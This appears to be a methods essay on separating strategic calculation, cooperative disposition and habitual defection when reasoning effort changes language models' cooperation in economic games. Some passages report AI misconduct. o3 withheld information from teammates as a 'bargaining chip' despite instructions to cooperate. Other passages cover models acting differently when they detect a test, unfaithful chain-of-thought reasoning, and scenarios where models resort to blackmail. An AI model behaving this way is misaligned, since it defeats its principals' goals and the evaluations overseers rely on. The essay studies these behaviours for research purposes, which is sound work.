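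The invented model from the first section, with disposition d and skill at calculation s, scores d + (1 − d)(1 − s) when the multiplier is 2, as before. When the multiplier is 6, successful calculation leads it to give, so its score is d + (1 − d)s.

| What more reasoning changes | Contributions, multiplier 2 | Contributions, multiplier 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation: s rises from 30% to 80%, d stays at 30% | 79% → 44% | 51% → 86% |
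| Disposition: d falls from 70% to 20%, s stays at 70% | 79% → 44% | 91% → 76% |
| Habit: the model starts keeping automatically in 44% of trials, d and s stay at 30% | 79% → 44% | 51% → 29% |

All three changes lower contributions in the standard game, so that game can't distinguish them. In the reversed game, better calculation raises contributions. A weaker disposition lowers them only a little, because a player who cares less about others still has a selfish reason to contribute. A stronger habit lowers them by the same proportion as in the standard game.

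Rand and Kraft-Todd used these two multipliers with people and also looked for learned habits of defection. Participants who had often played such games might have got used to keeping their money. If so, time pressure should have lowered their contributions when the multiplier was 6, because they had less time to notice that contributing would now earn them more. It lowered them by only 0.34 cents out of 40 (p = 0.737), so there was no sign of such a habit.

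A model that keeps its points in the reversed game may be trying to beat the other players rather than acting from habit. If three players contribute and one keeps, the one who keeps earns 550 and the others earn 450 each. Keeping always puts a player ahead of the contributors in its group, even when it lowers that player's own earnings, so a model that is trying to win will keep its points in both games.

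An experimenter could test whether a model defects out of competition or habit by adjusting the Harmony game so that a lone cooperator earns 3 and a lone defector earns 2. Cooperating would then earn more than defecting and put the player ahead of a defecting partner. A model that still defected would be following a habit or misreading the payoffs.

Raising the multiplier also raises the amounts at stake, which can by itself change how a model behaves. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Mistral Large defected more often in a prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs were larger, although the best choice was the same. One check is to run the standard game with 300 points each instead of 100. The stakes triple, but keeping the points still earns the most, so a model that responds only to which option earns the most should behave the same way.

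A high return doesn't reverse the prediction unless it is above 1. One game in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* has a return of 0.8, but contributors still lose 0.2 tokens for each token they contribute.

### A gift with no response to predict

Some players contribute only if they expect others to. If such a player reasons for longer in a one-shot public goods game and concludes that the others will free-ride, it won't contribute. This looks like greed, even though the player is as willing as before to cooperate with cooperators.

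The dictator game rules this out because the partner makes no decision, and the game also needs almost no arithmetic. So if a model gives less when it reasons more, the likely causes are less concern for the partner, a different reading of the task, or a habit of keeping points in games.

Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma allows a closer comparison. Removing the partner's choice makes the game one-sided, so the model either keeps 100 points or gives the partner 200. If more reasoning makes the model give less often in the original game but not in the one-sided version, its expectations about its partner probably explain the difference.

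An effect found in one of these games may not carry over to another. In *The Games We Play*, time pressure made people less prosocial in a dictator game but had a weaker effect in an ultimatum game. The study attributes this to which payoffs people looked at. Time pressure made them focus more on their own payoffs in the dictator game, where they already looked mostly at those, and less on their own in the ultimatum game.

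### When the same players meet again

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting now can leave a player worse off later. How much worse depends on the continuation probability, δ, the chance after each round that another will follow.

Tewolde and colleagues used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever.

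A player who always cooperates earns 2 in every round. Weighting each round by the chance of reaching it gives 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects now earns 3 in this round and then 1 in each later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Waiting to defect in a later round doesn't help, because the player faces the same comparison in every round. The threat is believable because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

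For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. The two prisoner's dilemmas in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* both have R = 3 and P = 1. The threshold is 1/2 in the ordinary version, where T is 5, and 2/3 in the harsh one, where T is 7.

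With Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs and δ at 0.8, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner earns 10 on average and defecting earns 7. With δ at 0.2, cooperating earns 2.5 and defecting earns 3.25. Better calculation should therefore raise cooperation in the first game and lower it in the second.

This prediction holds only if the model knows how its partner will respond. Above the threshold, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria, because a player who expects the partner always to defect should defect too. The experimenter can provide this knowledge by using a scripted partner and describing its strategy in the prompt. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used five scripted partners, including grim trigger and one that always cooperates, but didn't tell the model which one it faced. If told the strategy, a selfish player at a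 δ of 0.8 should cooperate with grim trigger but defect against a partner that always cooperates, earning 15 instead of 10. A player with a cooperative disposition has reason to cooperate with both.

The values of δ must also lie on both sides of the threshold. Tewolde and colleagues found that changing δ between 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 did not affect how well repetition sustained cooperation. All three values are above the threshold of 1/2, so this result doesn't show that the models ignored the future.

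*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) used a wider range, with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that the game would end after each round. At 75%, Google's Gemini always defected, as calculation would recommend when future rounds are unlikely. OpenAI's model always cooperated, which could reflect a cooperative disposition or a failure to account for the shorter future. Running OpenAI's model again at a higher reasoning effort would help distinguish the two, because more reasoning should make it defect more if it had failed to account for the shorter future.

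### A known last round

A known last round works like a one-shot game, so calculation favours defecting in it. Calculation may also favour defecting earlier. If both players will defect in the last round whatever happens, neither can reward cooperation in the round before, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Economists call this backward induction.

The prompt has to state clearly which round is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports models that cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15 of a prisoner's dilemma. An earlier version of the paper described the game as having a known maximum length, in which case self-interested players should defect throughout. But the prompts didn't include that limit, so sustained cooperation could have been in the models' own interest.

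*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) offers a good design for this comparison. In some sessions, the game continues after each round with probability δ, and in others it has a fixed length that the players know. An experimenter should match the average lengths to keep the two kinds of session comparable. If δ is 0.8, the random sessions last five rounds on average, so the fixed sessions should also have five.

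If a model cooperates while the game may continue but defects in a known last round, its earlier cooperation probably depended on getting cooperation in return. If it writes that no rounds remain and still cooperates at high reasoning effort, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with generous partners, strategic calculation can't explain the choice. This is direct evidence of a cooperative disposition, even if the model is only reciprocating its partner's earlier generosity.

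### When helping costs nothing

In a task where players lose nothing by helping, calculation gives a selfish player no reason to refuse. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (April 2026), by Advait Yadav, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, describes such an experiment. Ten copies of one model work for an imaginary company over 20 rounds. Each copy starts with a different share of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks to complete. Every task requires four specific pieces, and a public directory shows who holds them.

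Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. Every agent's prompt includes an instruction to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue.

A simple program completes about 204 tasks by requesting everything it needs, sending whatever others request and submitting tasks immediately. The table gives four models' output as a share of that total. To find out why some models fell far short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time.

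| Model | No automation | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

When the software answered every request, o3 did almost as well as the perfect program, so it could ask for information and submit its tasks. When the software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, its score stayed very low. Yadav, Black and Sourbut conclude that o3 was withholding information.

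Withholding was probably only part of the problem. In the runs with automatic requests, o3 submitted just 43% of the tasks for which it held every piece, and o3-mini submitted 61%. Failing to submit such a task lowers the group's score but isn't withholding.

The researchers also asked the agents to write private thoughts in each round and searched them for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting their own tasks first. They classed 39.3% of o3's thoughts as defection, compared with 0% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt asked for these thoughts as part of the reply, so they aren't the hidden chain of thought that o3 produces before replying. Keyword matching is also crude, since a search for "withhold" would count a decision not to withhold. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts counted as defection, although its score with automatic requests was nearly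 as low as o3's.

Selfish calculation could still explain some of the withholding. Sending a piece of information doesn't reduce the sender's revenue, but withholding it might persuade another agent to offer something in return. One of o3's thoughts describes a piece as "a great bargaining chip". The prompt also showed every agent's revenue, which may have encouraged the agents to compete. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49% when the researchers hid the revenues, public messages and the agents' earlier thoughts, but they hid all three together, so the cause of the increase is uncertain.

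Some agents may have misunderstood the rules. In another of its thoughts, o3 recommends waiting before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders keep a copy of what they send. The instructions used the word "transfer" for sending information, which could suggest that the sender gives it up.

Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they sent raised o3's output from about 34 tasks to 100. We would expect this increase from a selfish agent that had no reason to help without the payment, but also from a model that took the payment as a hint about what the experimenter wanted.

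A simpler task would work better for a same-model comparison. The model could receive 100 points either way and choose whether another player gets 0 or 100. There would be nothing to trade and no later round, although a model that wanted to finish ahead of the other player could still choose 0.

### The predictions side by side

The table gives the expected change in cooperation as reasoning effort rises, if only one thing changes. These predictions assume that the model can still make mistakes at low effort and that its cooperation rate is far enough from 0% and 100% to rise or fall.

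| Game | Calculation improves | Cooperative disposition weakens | Habitual defection grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, return per token 0.5 | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Public goods game, return per token 1.5 | Rises | Little change or a small fall | Falls |
| Dictator game | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, δ of 0.8, known grim-trigger partner | Rises | Little change or a small fall | Falls |
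| Known last round of a prisoner's dilemma | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Free help, with no trading | No change | Falls | Falls |

More than one of these changes can happen at once. If contributions fall at a return of 0.5 and rise at 1.5, and gifts in the dictator game also fall, the model has probably become both better at calculating and less willing to give. If its gifts stay the same, better calculation is enough to explain the results.

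A weaker cooperative disposition and a stronger habit of defecting are harder to tell apart, because they lower cooperation in almost the same games. The best way to distinguish them is by how far contributions fall in the reversed public goods game. In the invented example, a model with no cooperative disposition would still contribute in 70% of trials out of self-interest, while habitual defection could push its contributions to zero.

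In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, as in the standard public goods game, all three explanations predict that cooperation will fall as the model reasons more. The last round becomes useful when compared with the open-ended game against a grim-trigger partner, where only calculation predicts that cooperation will rise.

### Leaving room for cooperation to rise or fall

These predictions are no use if the model almost never or almost always cooperates at low effort. More reasoning can't noticeably lower a rate that is already near 0% (a floor) or raise one that is already near 100% (a ceiling). With 100 trials at each effort level, even a drop from 4% to 0% could easily be due to chance.

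Floors, where models almost never cooperate, are now common in one-shot games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. But the experimenter's instructions can help produce a floor. Tewolde and colleagues, for instance, told their models to maximise their own points. An experiment on disposition should leave out such instructions.

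More realistic situations may also help. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which uses high-stakes scenarios, both players cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. But this is an average, so a particular model could still cooperate almost never in some scenarios and almost always in others.

Telling a model that its partner thinks as it does can raise cooperation too, but it changes the calculation. Six of the nine models that Kundu and colleagues tested always defected when told that their similarity to the partner was 0%, and always cooperated when told it was 100%. With Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs, a model that believes its partner will make the same choice with probability q expects 2q from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) from defecting, so cooperating looks better if q is above 3/4. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, but a selfish model could follow it. The prompt therefore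 shouldn't describe the partner as a copy of the model.

The experimenter can also adjust the payoffs. In a four-player public goods game, multipliers of 1.2, 2, 2.8 and 3.6 return 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 tokens to the contributor for each token contributed. A player earns the most by keeping every token at all four multipliers, but at a return of 0.9 contributing a token loses only 0.1, so a model that never contributes at 0.5 may sometimes contribute at 0.9. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) criticises studies that describe a model by its cooperation rate under a single set of payoffs, which is another reason to try several.

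Ceiling effects are more likely in the reversed game. Rand and Kraft-Todd's participants gave nearly everything when the multiplier was 6, and a model may do the same without reasoning. A multiplier of 4.4, which returns 1.1 tokens for each one contributed, makes the gain less obvious. Seven players and a multiplier of 8.4 give a return of 1.2, which is harder to work out quickly. Researchers could also place the most profitable contribution partway up the scale, as Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund did with people, so that mistakes can go in either direction.

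A trial run at the lowest reasoning effort, with perhaps 50 decisions for each multiplier, will show where the model's contribution rate has room to rise or fall. The experimenter should look for one return below 1 and one above 1 at which the model contributes in roughly 20% to 80% of decisions. The main experiment then needs new decisions at every level of effort. Reusing the trial decisions would bias the comparison, because the experimenter chose the returns partly for the contribution rates they happened to produce in the trial.

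If a model contributes little or nothing in the standard game whatever the payoffs, the reversed game can still test for habit. A model that never contributes at a return of 0.9 but always does at 1.1 is responding to the payoffs, so it isn't defecting out of habit. Testing whether reasoning weakens its disposition to cooperate would then require the dictator game or the free-help task, provided the model gives something in those at low reasoning effort.

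## Ruling out other reasons for a change in giving

A model may give less when it reasons more even if it is neither planning better nor less willing to cooperate. It may have misread the payoffs at low effort, recognised the game at high effort, or worked out that it was being tested. It may also have assumed a goal that nobody gave it, or inferred one from the instruction to reason. Controls for these explanations are useful only if the effort setting changed the model's reasoning as intended. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), raising the effort level of Claude Opus 5 made the model reason more often, but not more deeply when it did.

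### Misread payoffs

A model that answers at once may overlook that four players share the doubled pot, and contribute because it expects to profit. With more reasoning, it corrects the mistake and keeps its points, even though it is as willing as before to give something up for the other players.

Comprehension questions can show whether a model understands the game. In *The power of moral words* (2019), human participants had to say which choice would earn them the most and which would earn the other person the most. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) asked language models similar questions about the rules of a prisoner's dilemma, the earlier moves and the running totals. The table gives questions for the all-or-nothing public goods game with four players and 100 points each.

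| Question | Answer, multiplier 2 | Answer, multiplier 6 |
|---|---|---|
| If all four players contribute, how many points do you end with? | 200 | 600 |
| If only you contribute, how many do you end with? | 50 | 150 |
| If you keep your points and the other three contribute, how many do you end with? | 250 | 550 |
| If exactly two of the others contribute, which choice earns you more? | Keeping (200 against 150) | Contributing (450 against 400) |
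| Which of your choices leaves the four players with more in total? | Contributing | Contributing |

For repeated games, *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) has a quiz that also covers when a new round starts and what a player would earn over four rounds.

The experimenter should ask each question many times at every effort level and tell the model to reply with only the answer. These runs should be separate from the game, because a question about payoffs just before the choice would prompt the model to compare the payoffs even at low effort.

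If accuracy rises and contributions fall between the same two effort levels, misreading is a likely explanation. In the reversed game, contributions should rise between those levels. If the model answers nearly everything correctly at low effort, misreading can't explain much of the change.

But a model that can work out the payoffs may not do so when it chooses a move. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units. Over ten rounds, the players build up a common pool, and each can pay in nothing, 2 units or 4 units per round. Unless the group reaches a target of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a stated probability. In separate calls, the researchers asked the models whether a player earns more on average by paying 2 every round and reaching the target, or by paying nothing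 and missing it. Paying earns more when the risk is above 50%.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, but they paid almost the same amount at low and high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain this. Huynh and colleagues also suggest that a question may prompt a model to calculate, while a request to act may bring out a default behavior.

A model may contribute more at low effort because it fails to work out the payoffs or to use them. An experimenter can test for this by using a game prompt that lists the payoffs for every case at all effort levels. If contributions at low effort then drop towards the high-effort rate, the model had probably been failing in one of these ways.

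### Recognising a textbook game

More reasoning may also help a model recognise a game from its training data, which could produce the habitual defection described earlier. Training-data contamination occurs when a test, or something close to it, appears in the training data. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that researchers can't tell by observation alone whether seemingly emergent behaviour comes from leaked training data.

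*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tests how much a game's presentation matters. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, naming an action each time without reasoning. The researchers first removed the game's name. They then changed every payoff x to 2x + 1, which doesn't change the best choices, and finally replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often one of the two copies cooperated.

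| Presentation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also changed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Labels also replaced | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost every time until the labels changed. Llama-3-8B defected when the prompt named the game but cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs appeared in a neutral task, although its cooperation rate varied widely between runs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it defected because it recognised the named game, not because it compared the payoffs. A model can therefore give a textbook response without any written reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning made the three larger models defect much more often in the named game. But the researchers ran the other versions only without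 reasoning, so it isn't clear whether recognising the game caused the increase in defection.

Unfamiliar payoffs alone barely affected the larger models, so disguising the game should also involve changing the labels and wording. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) called the two actions blue and yellow, and never named the game or mentioned a prison. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* used Option A for defection and Option B for cooperation, the reverse of the order in Li and Shirado's prompts. Using both orders would also control for a preference for the first option.

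Leaving out the pot and the multiplier can disguise a public goods game further. For example, each of four participants starts with 70 units and chooses circle or square. Those who choose square keep their 70 units, while each participant who chooses circle gives them up, and all four participants, including the one who chose it, then receive 35. This is the standard game with a multiplier of 2, but it doesn't look much like a textbook version.

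Neutral labels hide the game and also remove words like "cooperate", which sounds like the right thing to do. A model may respond to that even if it has never seen a prisoner's dilemma. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compared standard, moralised and risk-focused descriptions of one payoff matrix for a similar reason. The experimenter should therefore measure the effect of reasoning within each description. If reasoning lowers giving under the textbook wording but not in the disguised version, this suggests that the model is recognising the game or responding to particular words. The comparison needs similar contribution rates at low reasoning effort, because a disguise that already lowers giving leaves less room for reasoning to lower it.

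In separate runs, the experimenter can ask the model whether the rules match a known game. If the model identifies the disguised game only at high effort, the disguise has failed in the condition where it matters most.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that realises it is being tested may give more if it thinks the testers are checking for kindness, or less if it thinks they are measuring strategic skill. Game prompts make it easy to suspect a test. Li and Shirado's prompts, for instance, begin by telling the model that it is participating in a game.

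Some evidence suggests that reasoning models are better at spotting tests. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, compared thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3-80B, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2. Although the prompts told each model that it was helping a real user, the thinking versions classed the interaction as an evaluation more often, by 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points. But the thinking and ordinary versions are different models, so the difference could come from training.

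*Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, a small experiment at the British government's AI Security Institute, compared a model's behavior with and without thinking while keeping its weights fixed. Other researchers had trained the Llama-based model on documents claiming that evaluators like Python code with type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program uses, so extra type hints showed that the model was responding to a test. With thinking on, it used them in about 70% of answers when the prompt described a test and 12% when it described ordinary use. When the model was told not to think, the rates were about 25% and 11%.

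Reasoning made this model respond much more strongly to being in a test, but the researchers had already told it about the test in the prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning helps a model detect subtler signs of a test. The researchers had also chosen a model trained to respond to testing, and the results depended heavily on the exact wording of the prompts.

Training can increase test awareness without making reasoning longer. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that during part of o3's reinforcement learning, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote about being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A wider category, reasoning about how the task might be graded or monitored, increased even in one test where the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. The tests included a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The weights changed during this training, so the rise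 can't explain a difference between effort levels in one finished model, but it means that a result from an older model may not hold for a newer one.

Suspecting a test may also make a model reason longer. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that exam-like wording lengthened the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems at medium and high effort, without consistently improving its accuracy. An experimenter who compared long reasoning with short reasoning at the same effort level could therefore mistake an effect of test awareness for one of reasoning.

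One way to look for awareness of being tested is to search the reasoning for remarks about testing. The search should distinguish recognising a familiar problem ("This is a classic public goods game") from suspecting an evaluation ("they want to see whether I cooperate"), as the scoring in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found few visible remarks about testing, but treats the count as a lower limit because a model may be aware of a test without writing about it.

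Researchers can also drop the trials that contain such remarks and repeat the analysis. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), these remarks stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and dropping them barely changed the main comparison. In a test of reasoning effort, though, this would repeat the mistake of excluding people who missed a deadline. Longer chains give a model more chances to mention testing, so the filter would remove more high-effort trials than low-effort ones. The filter also misses awareness that the model doesn't express. UK AISI regenerated the model's answers until they no longer mentioned evaluation, and about half still contained type hints.

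Varying what the model believes about the test is safer. At each effort level, some prompts could describe the game as a test of generosity and others as a test of strategic skill. If the description barely changes giving, a suspicion the model forms on its own is unlikely to account for a large effect. If the description changes giving much more at high effort, awareness of being tested could explain at least part of the result. Telling the model that the situation is real is a weaker control. In one of Baek and colleagues' experiments, models told they were in ordinary use still classed 15% to 55% of interactions as evaluations.

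With open weights, experimenters can also steer a model's internal activity towards or away from awareness of being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* did this and found that some reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test. If steering a model away from test awareness removed the difference in giving between low and high effort, that would be stronger evidence that test awareness caused the difference than if a change in wording removed it.

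### The goal a model assumes

Instructing a model to maximize its own payoff tests how well it pursues that goal, so a model that contributes less at high reasoning effort may only be following the instruction better. Leaving out the goal is also a problem, because the model then has to infer one. With more reasoning, it may conclude that a player in a game should collect as many points as possible.

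Huynh and colleagues compared these two kinds of prompt without varying how much the models reasoned. When the risk of catastrophe was zero, paying into the pool cost the player money and helped nobody. One prompt used neutral wording and stated no goal. The other kept that wording but added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average payment per player, out of 40 units.

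| Model | No goal | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The goal sentence nearly eliminated these payments in two models and greatly reduced them in a third. The payments it removed benefited no one, so generosity can't explain them. The sentence may have worked by telling the models to be selfish, or just by giving them a clear aim to check their choices against. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed to test a goal about the group's payoff to tell these two explanations apart.

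A test of reasoning should include all three versions (no goal, own payoff and group payoff) at every effort level. The two goal sentences should differ only in whose points they mention. In the standard public goods game, as a model's calculation improves, it should keep its points more often if it pursues its own payoff and contribute more often if it pursues the group's. If a model given the group goal keeps its points more often as effort increases, it is probably repeating the textbook answer or has not understood the goal.

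If giving falls only when the prompt states no goal, the model may have become less willing to give, or it may have assumed that it should maximise its own points. A fourth version of the prompt, which adds that there is no score to maximise and no correct answer, helps to separate these explanations. If the fall disappears, an assumed goal is the better explanation. The assumption would still matter outside the experiment, since a model may make it whenever its instructions are vague, but a user could prevent it by stating what they want.

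### Slanted instructions to reason

An instruction to reason can also change a model's goal. Even if the wording avoids this, the model may still add a step about self-interest, as GPT-4o did in Li and Shirado's study, so its reasoning may not be neutral.

Information that appears in every condition can also matter more once a model reasons. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prompt named the game as the prisoner's dilemma and stated that mutual defection was its equilibrium. Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly, but defected almost every time after step-by-step reasoning. Removing the statement about the equilibrium didn't affect the model's direct answers, but the researchers didn't try removing it in the reasoning condition. Some of the drop in cooperation could therefore come from the model using that statement only when it reasons.

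An experimenter can compare three instructions of about the same length: to consider the model's own outcome, to consider everyone's outcome, or only to reason. If giving falls under the first and rises under the second, the model is following the content of the instruction. In a fourth condition, the experimenter could have the model write the same amount about something irrelevant, such as how to arrange books on a shelf, before it chooses. If giving falls there too, the fall can be explained without strategic calculation or selfish wording.

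### What written reasoning can show

Suppose a model writes "free-riding is optimal" and then keeps its points. The sentence is evidence that calculation affected the choice, because the model could use it when writing its answer. But the model may have decided to keep the points before it wrote anything, or been influenced by something it didn't mention. The sentence is also a correct statement about the payoffs, so a generous model could write it and still contribute.

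A simple check is to compare how often the sentence appears before each choice. If it appears in 80 of 90 trials where the model keeps its points and 8 of 10 where the model contributes, the rates are 89% and 80%. The sentence then does little to distinguish the two choices, even though it appears in most of the trials where the model keeps its points.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju, 2026) measured this by editing a step in the text to see whether the answer changed, and by activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run. For Qwen3-4B, editing suggested that 88.2% of the steps affected the answer, but the figure was 76.9% with patching. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached only 54.8% with patching, and its rate fell from 68%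 on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones.

A model's written reasoning often affects its answer, but not always, and editing the text can overstate the effect. This evidence comes from problems that require several linked steps. A model can choose between keeping and contributing without working through any steps, so its written reasoning may influence that choice less.

Stated motives need to be read with particular caution. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) studied test scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether they did, though a reader might have taken them for the reason. In a public goods game, "I want the most points for myself" could have just as little effect on a model's choice.

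Researchers may not be able to read a model's reasoning at all. *Propensity Inference* (2026) had to limit one analysis to certain models because the reasoning of many others was available only in summary or not at all.

### Changing the reasoning to see whether the choice changes

*Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the game instead of the text. The experimenter alters the factor the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes too. If a model writes that it is keeping its points because each point contributed returns only 0.5, the experimenter raises the return to 1.5. If it writes that the others will probably free-ride, the experimenter tells it that they have already contributed. A model that still keeps its points after such a change probably had some other reason.

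A more direct test changes the reasoning itself. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) alters one step at a time, keeps the other steps fixed and counts a step as faithful if the answer changes. But the later steps may still contain the original conclusion. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by deleting everything after the altered step. It also analyses only problems the model first answered correctly. Experimenters can't select choices about sharing this way, because no choice is correct.

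Edits written by a researcher can have weak effects because the model would never have written them. Macar found that such edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling, which means cutting the chain of thought at some point and having the model write the rest many times. The experimenter can also take the replacement sentence from one of these resampled continuations, so that the edit is something the model might have written.

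In a public goods game, the experimenter would start with a high-effort chain that ends in keeping. Suppose it contains a payoff comparison ("keeping earns 50 more whatever the others do") and later a goal ("I want the most points for myself"). For each of these sentences, the experimenter generates 100 continuations after the original and 100 after a replacement. These results are invented:

| Last sentence before the new continuation | Continuations that end in keeping |
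|---|---|
| Original payoff comparison | 90 of 100 |
| Replacement that only restates the rules | 86 of 100 |
| Original goal | 94 of 100 |
| Replacement that states no goal | 41 of 100 |

In this chain, the goal had a large effect on the choice. The payoff comparison seems to have had little, but the model may have repeated it later, so the experimenter should search the continuations for it. Macar measures how many times a researcher must resample before a sentence's content disappears, then measures that content's effect using only versions in which it never returns. If removing the comparison this way still doesn't change the choice, the model may have compared the payoffs without writing anything down, or the comparison may never have mattered. Changing the multiplier can help distinguish these possibilities, since a model that silently compares payoffs should respond to the new return.

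The experimenter should repeat the test on many reasoning chains, including some that end in contributing, and replace unrelated sentences as a control. If replacing unrelated sentences changes the choice as often as replacing the goal sentence does, the choice is sensitive to any disturbance, and the test gives little evidence that the goal sentence in particular affects it.

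## Analysing the results, with a worked example

Suppose an experimenter tests three models in two public goods games, one with a return of 0.5 per token and one with a return of 1.5. All figures for models A, B and C are invented. At low reasoning effort, each model gives in 60% of runs in both games. They differ only at high effort:

| Invented model | Giving at return 0.5, low → high effort | Giving at return 1.5, low → high effort | Payoff-sensitive part | General shift |
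|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% → 30% | 60% → 90% | 30 points | 0 points |
| B | 60% → 60% | 60% → 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| C | 60% → 30% | 60% → 30% | 0 points | −30 points |

In the first game alone, A and C look identical. The last two columns separate them by combining the changes in both games.

The payoff-sensitive part is half the difference between the two changes. Model A's giving rose by 30 points in the game where giving benefits the giver and fell by 30 in the game where it doesn't, so its payoff-sensitive part is (30 − (−30)) / 2 = 30. The general shift is the average of the two changes, which for A is (30 + (−30)) / 2 = 0. Model C's giving fell by 30 points in both games, so its payoff-sensitive part is 0 and its general shift is −30.

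### What the two parts can mean

When model A reasoned more, it moved towards whichever choice earned more, and by the same amount in each game. Better strategic calculation is enough to explain that. Model C gave less when it reasoned more, even where giving would have earned it more, so better calculation can't explain the change.

A weaker cooperative disposition can't fully explain C's results either. In the earlier invented formula, mistakes raise giving in one game and lower it equally in the other. The average of the two games is therefore (1 + d) / 2, where d is the model's disposition, whatever its skill. All three models average 60% at low effort, so d is 20% for each. Model A still averages 60% at high effort, so its disposition is unchanged, though its skill has risen from 50% to about 88%. Model C's average drops to 30%, but even a model with no cooperative disposition would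 average 50%. Something else must be making C keep its points, such as a habit of defecting or a wish to finish ahead of the other players.

Model B's two zeros are harder to interpret. More reasoning may not have changed its choices, or the high setting may not have produced more reasoning. The token counts would show whether it did. B also gives equally often whether or not giving is in its interest. A model that ignored the payoffs and picked the first option 60% of the time would do the same, so B's 60% rate of giving is weak evidence of generosity.

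The general shift measures disposition only indirectly. Under the formula it is half the change in d, and a change in d also affects the payoff-sensitive part. In the earlier example, where d fell from 70% to 20% and skill stayed the same, the general shift is −25 points and the payoff-sensitive part is +10 points. The payoff-sensitive part rises because the model now makes more of its choices out of self-interest.

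### How a ceiling distorts the split

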